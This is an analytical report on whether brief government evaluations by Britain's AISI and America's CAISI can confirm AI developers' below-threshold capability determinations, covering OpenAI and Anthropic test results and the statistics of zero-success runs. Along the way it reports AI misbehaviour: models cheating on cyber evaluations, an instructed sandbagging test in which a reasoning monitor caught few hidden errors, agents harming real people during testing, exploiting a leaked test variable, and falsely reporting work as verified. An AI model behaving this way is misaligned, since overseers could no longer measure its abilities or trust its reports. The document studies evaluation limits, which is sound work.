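# Can short government tests confirm that an AI model is below a danger threshold?

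## Thresholds, developers' determinations and government tests

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and promises stronger protections once one of its models has such an ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish one. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers these protections. Before releasing a model, the developer decides whether it has reached each threshold. A formal conclusion that it has not is called a below-threshold determination. Government bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States often test the same models, sometimes for only a few weeks before release. These tests can show that a determination is wrong, but it is much less clear that they can ever confirm one, partly because the time is short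 and partly because of limits on what any test can show.

### What a threshold commits a developer to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) is a fairly typical example of these documents. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each area of risk (an account of how a model could contribute to severe harm) and derives thresholds from it. The main areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model past a threshold until it has built adequate safeguards. The thresholds have two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways.

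The thresholds for each area are more specific than these general definitions. According to the wording quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High in AI self-improvement when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer". Nobody can test for this directly, because it describes an effect on a whole research staff. The developer has to find proxy tasks and decide what score on them would be worrying.

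If OpenAI rates a model High, the protections it requires depend on the area. AI Lab Watch lists security controls for all three areas, plus safeguards against misuse before outside users get a model rated High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. However, AI Lab Watch noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond at that level.

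Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI initially said only that Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded more firmly that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI accepted that it therefore needed stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company is also rewriting the framework, so the details of the levels may change.

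If a developer concludes that a model is below the threshold, the extra protections never come into force, and the developer can release the model with its ordinary ones. The decision also stays inside the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision, The Decoder reports. A finding that the model is above the threshold would mean delay and engineering work for the company making the determination. That is a good reason to want an outside opinion, though it doesn't make the determination false.

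### AISI and CAISI

In Britain, second opinions come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and had studied over 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It tests whether models can help with chemical and biological misuse or cyber attacks, how far they can act on their own, how they affect society, and how well developers' safeguards withstand attempts to break them.

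In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) described its role as a secondary check, and it has never presented itself as a licensing authority. It wrote in the same account that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that it is not a regulator, and that it bears no responsibility for developers' release decisions.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI also has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how fragile this arrangement can be. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* traces the story to Politico, which relied on two anonymous sources,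 one of them a senior US administration official.) AISI itself wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

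The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In 2024 it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and it was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name appears on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and fits a presidential order from the end of September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The NIST page still lists an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, under the name CAISI.

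CAISI covers a narrower range of risks than AISI. NIST has it focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Like AISI, it works through voluntary agreements with developers. When CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

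CAISI does this on a budget of only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The center also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, the article reports. Two anonymous former officials told the news agency that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. For anyone outside government, the lack of published research is probably the biggest of these problems. CAISI may know a great deal about a model, but nobody else can use its findings to judge a developer's determination if it doesn't publish them.

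### What testers receive

The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model is able to do what was asked. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists this among the institute's basic needs, along with the ability to switch safeguards off, access for fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), and regular talks with the developer's specialists, who know the model best and can share their internal results.

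How much of this testers get varies. CAISI says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they don't always do so. The most generous publicly described arrangement is in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May to August 2025, AISI had access to helpful-only variants, prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released, the company's internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI made fixes in response.

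But that project involved breaking and repairing safeguards across two product launches, not testing whether a model fell below a threshold. OpenAI says ongoing work of this kind can go deeper than a one-off evaluation before release.

### From first access to report

The question in this report usually arises with one-off evaluations. As AISI described the process in 2024, it designs the tests well before the model arrives, because a release may be imminent, and approves a plan before it starts to set up the model. The plan covers the tasks, the scoring, the comparisons with human performance or earlier models, the approach to getting the best out of the model, and a draft of the report with the kinds of headline claims to expect. During the testing window, the period of access before release, AISI adapts prompts and tools to the particular model and runs the tests.

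The developer then hands over a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. It may not be the version that goes on sale. AISI was considering doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models similar enough to the final one, but it acknowledged that how to define "similar enough" was an open scientific question.

Testing proceeds in tiers, and AISI called the scheme a work in progress:

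| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Prompts and tools fitted to the model by hand, some work by human experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, possibly studies of people working with the model | Several weeks |

Testers move up a tier when the quicker tests turn up something concerning or surprising. This makes sense for a small team looking for danger, but it is awkward for below-threshold determinations. A model that looks weak in the light tier may never face the heavier ones, so testing generally stops earliest for the models that a developer most wants to declare below a threshold. AISI says that light tests give low confidence that they have found the most the model can do, and it names false negatives in the lower tiers (where a test misses a capability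 the model has) as an unsolved problem.

After quality checks, AISI reports its findings to the developer before the model is released, so that the company can still act on them. AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate. A public summary may follow. The institute keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tailor a model to the tests, and it aims to publish only a selection of its results.

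Problems on the tester's side can also interrupt testing. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. A model whose testing window fell entirely within the pause would have missed AISI's riskiest cyber tests, regardless of its capabilities.

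### Why "can" is easier to show than "cannot"

Suppose the ability in question is breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. If the model does it once in a fair test, the tester is finished: the model can. If the model fails, the tester knows that it failed with those prompts, those tools, that computing budget and that number of tries. "The model cannot do it" is a claim about all the other combinations as well. Write *c* for one complete set of conditions. Then:

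- "The model can do X" means that it succeeds under at least one *c*.
- "The model cannot do X" means that it fails under every *c*.

Tests in a short window cover a small sample of the possible conditions. A single success shows that the model can reach at least that level, which gives a lower bound on its capability. A below-threshold determination is a claim that the model cannot exceed a certain level, which is an upper bound, and no number of failures in the sample is enough by itself to establish one.

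In practice, "every" need only cover the conditions that a determined attacker could actually bring about. Even so, elicitation, the search for the best that a model can do, is hard. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get near the best performance that a well-motivated actor could reach. It also found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the rest.

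In July 2025, while working with OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first believed that the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If CAISI had stopped earlier, it would have honestly reported that it knew of no working attack. This work tested a product's security rather than a model's abilities, but a test of abilities that ends too early can also miss what further work would find.

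Results suggesting that a model can do something also have some problems. The success may not be genuine, and a summary on the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* page reports that AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Tuning prompts on the tasks later used in the test can also make a model look more capable than it is. And because thresholds describe harm in the world while tests use safer stand-ins, even a genuine success needs an argument connecting it to the threshold. Testers can usually deal with these problems by examining the success closely. When a model fails, they have nothing comparable to inspect, because nobody made the attempt that would have worked.

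### Three verdicts

A tester who has finished work on a model can say one of three things about the developer's determination.

A tester *refutes* a developer's determination that a model is below a threshold when the tester has evidence showing that the model has reached it. The tester *fails to refute* the determination when the tester reports finding nothing that contradicts it, and *endorses* the determination when the tester says that their own evidence supports it.

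Failing to refute a determination and endorsing it are easy to confuse, because both can rest on the same null result, a test in which the capability did not appear. Two testers might each report that they saw no sign of a dangerous ability in a model. One ran automated question sets for three days on the public version. The other had a helpful-only version for several weeks, trained it further on relevant tasks, and had experts work on it. The first tester would very likely have reported the same thing even if the ability had been there. In statistics, the power of a test is the probability that it detects something that is present. A null result from a low-power test only fails to refute the determination. To endorse it, a tester needs grounds for thinking that the tests would probably have caught the capability and that they measured something relevant to the threshold.

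In 2024, AISI considered the science too young for outside evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a system is safe. A below-threshold determination is a narrower claim. It concerns one ability at one level, whereas "safe" covers every way a model might do harm, so a tester might be able to support the determination even if it could not certify the model as safe. Whether a government tester can do so in a few weeks is an open question.

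## How developers conclude that a model is below a threshold

A tester has to know what a developer based a below-threshold determination on before endorsing it. Developers publish much of their reasoning in system cards, documents that accompany new models and report how the company tested them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two below-threshold determinations alongside the Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, which means it judged the model to be below Critical there. It judged Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement.

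### Astra's biology tests

A model at the Critical level in biology could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a human. A direct test is impossible here too, so OpenAI asks what would hold such a project back. It hypothesizes that coming up with ideas and designing new pathogens are among the main obstacles, and gives the model harmless tasks that require similar design skills. In each task, the model receives some biological data and has to predict measurements or mutations it has not seen.

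For each task, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold, a score it treats as a sign, but not proof, that a model has reached the level. Where OpenAI reports scores for both the release version and a helpful-only version, the table gives the better score.

| What the model predicts | Astra's score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
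| How certain viruses interact with host cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How viruses of bacteria evolve alongside their hosts | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

Astra crossed none of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded from this that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

The cut-offs are the weakest part of this process. OpenAI admits that setting a cut-off is difficult for three of the four tests. It chose those three through rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a simple statistical baseline for the evolution test. For the fourth, the virus-shell test, it cites guidance from experts inside and outside the company. It calls all four cut-offs preliminary.

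OpenAI's tests for the High level have firmer cut-offs because it could compare the model with people. In one of them, 36 virologists answered questions about laboratory problems, and OpenAI set the cut-off at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%. The test may have faults, but a score above the cut-off has a clear meaning: the model did better than about 80% of the experts. OpenAI does not tie the 0.75 cut-off for host cells to human performance. A tester with the same data could confirm within days that Astra scores 0.45, but would find it much harder to check whether the cut-off should be 0.75 rather than, say, 0.40, which Astra would exceed.

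The result for the virus shell is the closest of the four. It is also puzzling, because OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed, yet Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. Perhaps this ability did not improve, or perhaps OpenAI's way of running the test failed to bring out an improvement. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

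All four tests concern design. OpenAI also lists coming up with ideas, practical help in the laboratory, operational help and laboratory automation among the obstacles it wants to monitor. Testing only design can be enough if design is indispensable, because a project without it would then fail, and if the four tasks are good stand-ins for design. OpenAI presents the indispensability of design as a hypothesis. It claims only that a low score on the protein test "may indicate limited Critical capabilities".

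OpenAI also warns that all its results are "a lower bound on potential capabilities". This weakens the support for its conclusion, because a model that scores 0.45 could have a true ability of 0.75. To conclude from the scores that the model is below the threshold, OpenAI needs some reason to think that its testers came close to the model's best performance. A government tester would need one too before endorsing that conclusion.

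A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this finding among the main points about the release. OpenAI does not suggest that Astra held back in the biology tests, but it concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that tried to.

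### Two tests that OpenAI retired

OpenAI reported two older tests for the Critical level one last time. In one, the model had to identify which of five similar proteins bind to a target. Exactly one in each set did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some interim checkpoints inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". A model that knew this would be right about a fifth of the time by guessing.

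A leak like this raises scores, so it doesn't weaken a finding that a model did badly. Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor and an old cut-off of 30%. But zero is a strange score on a test where picking one protein at random should sometimes work, and a careful tester would read the transcripts before treating it as evidence that Astra can't do the task.

In the other retired test, an AI model graded Astra's DNA designs. OpenAI worried that it would become hard to tell whether a strong model had learned more biology or had only learned to imitate the grader's mistakes. Astra beat a freely available design method in 11.27% of cases, far below the 90% cut-off OpenAI had used. OpenAI says it began working on replacements before it started testing Astra, so it probably didn't swap the tests to get a convenient result. The old tests would have led to the same conclusion anyway.

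### Astra and research work

OpenAI defines the High level in AI self-improvement by comparison with a mid-career research engineer. The closest thing to a direct test of that level uses 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reports that this is below its indicative threshold for High and notes that the model still solves only a subset of the difficult tasks.

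A score of 32 out of 41, which most people would probably call high on problems of this kind, need not mean that a model could do the rest of an engineer's job. OpenAI chose debugging partly because it expects the skill to improve early, because finding a bug often means searching through a lot of material but doesn't require building anything new. Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so a handful of them can determine which side of a cut-off a model falls on.

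The other tests include speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing open model with five hours of computing time, and entering data-science competitions. Astra did better than its predecessor at the small-model training task. OpenAI points out that this result doesn't show that Astra can run training at the scale of a frontier model, but it doesn't rule that out either.

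OpenAI had already dropped a test of research questions after a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Impossible problems are worse than leaked answers when a developer is deciding whether a model is below a threshold, because they make the model look weaker than it is.

### Mythos 5 and the wording of CB-2

Anthropic relies much less on cut-offs when it judges whether a model has reached a biology threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is the public version and has extra safeguards, while vetted partners get Mythos 5 with some of these removed. Under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical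 or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence against that judgment came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops against a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to produce a plan. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. On this one task, people without the specialist knowledge did as well with the model's help as people who had it,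 which is close to what CB-2 describes.

Anthropic weighed this against what experts saw when they worked with the model on other problems. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to go along with the user's plan even when it had identified flaws in it, and it did not account for how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic also could not test the model's designs in a laboratory.

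More generally, Anthropic said that models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of them takes a lot of skill. The point about skill seems weak, because CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which could presumably hire skilled people. Anthropic also expects that better tools and prompts would fix some of the failures, such as made-up citations and forgotten constraints. If so, its experts were partly observing the limits of their own elicitation.

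Anthropic and OpenAI both used a virus-shell test from Dyno Therapeutics, but they set very different cut-offs. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model, reasoning without example data, beats a simple use of an openly available protein model. Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic counts its performance on this task among the strongest evidence for CB-2. In OpenAI's version, the same kind of baseline scores 0.288 and Astra scores 0.528, but the cut-off is 0.600. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because OpenAI gives the model 5,000 labelled examples to learn from. Still, Astra would have exceeded the cut-off if OpenAI had used Anthropic's rule. Anthropic can set a low cut-off because it treats the test as an early warning, whereas OpenAI's determination depends directly on whether the score is above or below the cut-off.

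Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 is below the CB-2 threshold depends mainly on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it could probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. This does not cross CB-2, because helping an expert is different from replacing one. But the wording had changed only recently. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification in its card for Claude Opus 4.8, published less than two weeks before the card for Mythos 5.

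The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, disagreed that this was a clarification. He argued that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that it assumes the shortage of top specialists is the only bottleneck that matters. He seems to be right at least about the first point, since Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 might well have put the model over the threshold under the old wording. A government tester who agreed with all of Anthropic's observations could therefore still be unsure whether to endorse the determination, and further tests of the model would not settle the question.

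Anthropic has since reached similar conclusions about newer models. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was above CB-1 but below CB-2, and that it fell short of a sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 between CB-1 and CB-2, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that most of the case for this judgment depends on experts having seen the model fall short in strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance.

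### How Anthropic measures its own research pace

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It concluded that Mythos 5 met neither condition.

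Anthropic used to have a suite of tests that, if a model failed them, let the company be confident that the model lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up research meaningfully. Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one of the tests. Anthropic accepts that the suite therefore no longer shows that its models lack those abilities, and doesn't rely on it for its determination. The company also discovered that one of the tests had been running on varying hardware. On fixed hardware, the measured speed-up for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, rose from 42-fold to 61-fold. The error didn't change the determination, because the model was already far past the relevant cut-off, but an error of that size could have mattered in a closer case.

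The remaining evidence comes mostly from inside the company. The most important part is that staff had used Mythos 5 extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. Anthropic illustrates this with mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. (Anthropic used Claude to find these cases.) The sample includes no count of human engineers' mistakes, so an outsider cannot tell from it how far the model is from replacing a person.

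Anthropic judges the pace of research partly by internal measures, which it mostly keeps private for competitive reasons, and partly by an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, modestly above Mythos Preview, and was about as far above the long-term trend as that model had been. Anthropic reasons that if AI were already speeding up AI research in a compounding way, the new model would have moved further from the trend. This argument is sensible, but it depends on an acceleration showing up in the very next model. The margin of error for Mythos 5's score, from about 157 to 165, is also wide enough to be consistent with quite different rates of progress. METR, an outside evaluator, found that its results were consistent with an on-trend model but could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities.

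Anthropic can take a shortcut with less capable models by comparing them with one it has already placed below the threshold. It put Claude Sonnet 5 below the research threshold because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 relied on the finding that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. A government tester could check claims like these fairly quickly by running both models on the same tasks. But each comparison depends on the original determination being right. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, then showing that Sonnet 5 is weaker doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is below the threshold.

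### What an outsider could rerun

The four determinations mix evidence of quite different kinds:

| Determination | An outsider could rerun | Rests on internal data | Rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra below Critical in biology | The four prediction tests, with the unpublished data and a helpful-only model | The discussions behind the cut-offs | Where the cut-offs lie, and whether the tasks stand for dangerous design work |
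| Astra below High in self-improvement | Tests that use open models and public competitions | The 41 bugs, and a test on OpenAI's own hardware | Whether such tasks stand for an engineer's work |
| Mythos 5 below CB-2 | The prediction tests, and the expert exercises with new participants | The plans and ratings from the original exercises | What "functionally substitute" means |
| Mythos 5 below the research threshold | Comparisons with earlier models on public benchmarks | Records of staff use, and measures of research pace | What counts as dramatic acceleration |

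Rerunning a test would confirm a number that few people doubt. It would be more useful for a tester to try to beat the developer's score with better prompts and tools, or to ask a new group of experts to set the cut-offs before they see any results. Developers could share some of the internal data in confidence. A tester can form a view on the developer's judgments but cannot verify them by testing the model.

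### The "cannot rule out" default

In the examples so far, the developers assumed that a model was below a threshold until something showed otherwise. Developers sometimes assume the opposite, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Without waiting for firmer evidence, it encrypted the model's checkpoints, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and paused work that did not comply with the new rules.

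The extra weeks let OpenAI collect better evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of known security flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of them were in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. These results, and the attacks that the model developed against well-protected software in long runs, led OpenAI to its firmer conclusion in September.

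Anthropic had used the same default a year earlier. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports that Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help with weapons that called for them. Anthropic still applies this default to CB-1, and would classify a model as strong as Mythos 5 as having reached that threshold unless it had "compelling evidence to the contrary".

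The effect of a score below the cut-off depends on whether the developer assumes by default that the model is above or below the threshold. Astra scored 41.36% on one of OpenAI's High-level biology tests, where the cut-off was 54%. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, but the score was still 45.37%. Astra was over the cut-off on the other three tests, and OpenAI kept treating it as High as a precaution, adding that further laboratory studies might change this classification. At the Critical level, scores below a cut-off were enough for OpenAI to conclude that Astra was below the threshold.

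If a threshold counts as reached until the developer can rule it out, the developer can avoid the extra protections only by running a test strong enough to find the ability and finding nothing. If the threshold counts as not reached until someone shows that it is, a weak test that finds nothing has the same effect as a strong one that finds nothing, so the developer has little reason to pay for the strong one. The default also determines what happens when a government tester finds nothing after three days of automated questions. The protections stay on under the first rule, but under the second they stay off, and the developer can cite the government's result in support.

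But taking precautions for every threshold would be burdensome, and increasingly so as models improve and fewer can be ruled out. Anthropic's tests for automated research can no longer rule out any model. If Anthropic applied its CB-1 default to automated research, it would have to treat Mythos 5 as over the threshold, unless it accepted its own staff's experience as compelling evidence.

Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, even though it had placed the model below CB-2. If that placement was wrong, the blocks would reduce the harm from public use. They do little to prevent theft, and Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

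## What a run of failed attempts proves

If a model fails a dangerous task in every attempt, the number of attempts limits what the tester can conclude. This limit applies even to a perfect test, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate it.

### The bound from zero successes

If a model succeeds in a fixed share *p* of attempts and no attempt influences another, it fails *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so five failures are good evidence against a success rate that high. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail five times in a row 59% of the time, so the tester could hardly rule out that rate.

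Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They reject every success rate that would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the 95% upper limit. To find it, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With more than about 30 attempts, this is very close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended 3/*n* to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen in their own patients.

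| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A tester who has seen five failures therefore cannot rule out that the model succeeds in almost half of its attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended network in 30% of its runs, a rate that would worry almost anyone. It will still fail every run in 17% of five-run tests (0.7⁵) and 3% of ten-run tests (0.7¹⁰).

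The limit falls quickly at first, but each further halving takes about twice as many attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the limit for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. But a model that answers harmfully once in a thousand requests would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers across all 520.

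### When an attacker can try many times

A success rate of 1% is low for someone with a single attempt, but someone with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After *n* failures, the upper limit is the success rate at which *n* further attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A tester who has watched a model fail 100 times therefore cannot rule out, by the usual standard, that an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding.

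A success rate of 1% is probably more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology, because the consequences of a failed attempt differ. An attacker who aims a model at a web server learns quickly whether an attack has worked and can often try again, while someone who follows a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks of work and never find out what went wrong.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how repeating a question affects refusals, using 313 harmful questions and five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when each was asked once. When each was asked 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automatic grader judged the answers, and its mistakes would also add up over 10,000 tries, so the true figure may be lower. The experiment tested what a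 model is willing to do rather than what it is able to do, but rare successes at a hard task would add up in the same way.

Many dangerous tasks consist of a series of steps, as in the attacks on simulated networks that AISI uses in its cyber tests. Models rarely complete every step, so testers sometimes start the model at each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what a record of only failures in such tests implies about a longer campaign. In their example, the task has four steps and the model has failed ten times at each. The tester wants to be 97.5% confident that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of completing all four. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the record supports that conclusion for a campaign of up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the attacker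 keeps their progress after a failure, the limit is only ten attempts.

The gap is so large because 40 failures are still compatible with a success rate of nearly 9% at each step. At that rate, an attacker who has to start over after a failure gets the necessary four successes in a row about six times in 100,000, while an attacker who keeps their progress needs only four successes in total. The test results don't show whether real attackers could save their progress, so a tester has to find that out separately. The calculation also assumes that the model does no better at a step it has reached by itself than at one where the tester placed it.

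### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers have the same problem. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. The blog post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he made an exception in the same essay for programs with a finite set of possible inputs, because someone could try them all. This exception is of little use for AI models, because nobody can try every prompt, tool and sequence of actions.

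Because engineers could not test everything, they turned to statistics. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued similarly that society often demands more reliability from critical software than engineers can achieve, and even more often demands more than they can demonstrate.

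However, these results are about extremely small failure rates. Butler and Finelli describe an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach the same level. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

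A capability threshold for AI need not involve such tiny numbers. If a success rate of 10% is the smallest that would matter, 29 failures in a row are enough to put the upper limit below it. A tester needs 299 failures if that rate is 1%, and nearly 300,000 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur concludes from figures like these that ordinary test sets are adequate for common harms and hopeless for very rare ones. That seems right arithmetically, but 299 attempts are practical only if each is a short question. Testers will not repeat an exercise like Anthropic's crop-protection study 299 times in a testing window of a few weeks.

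### How far a null result should change a tester's mind

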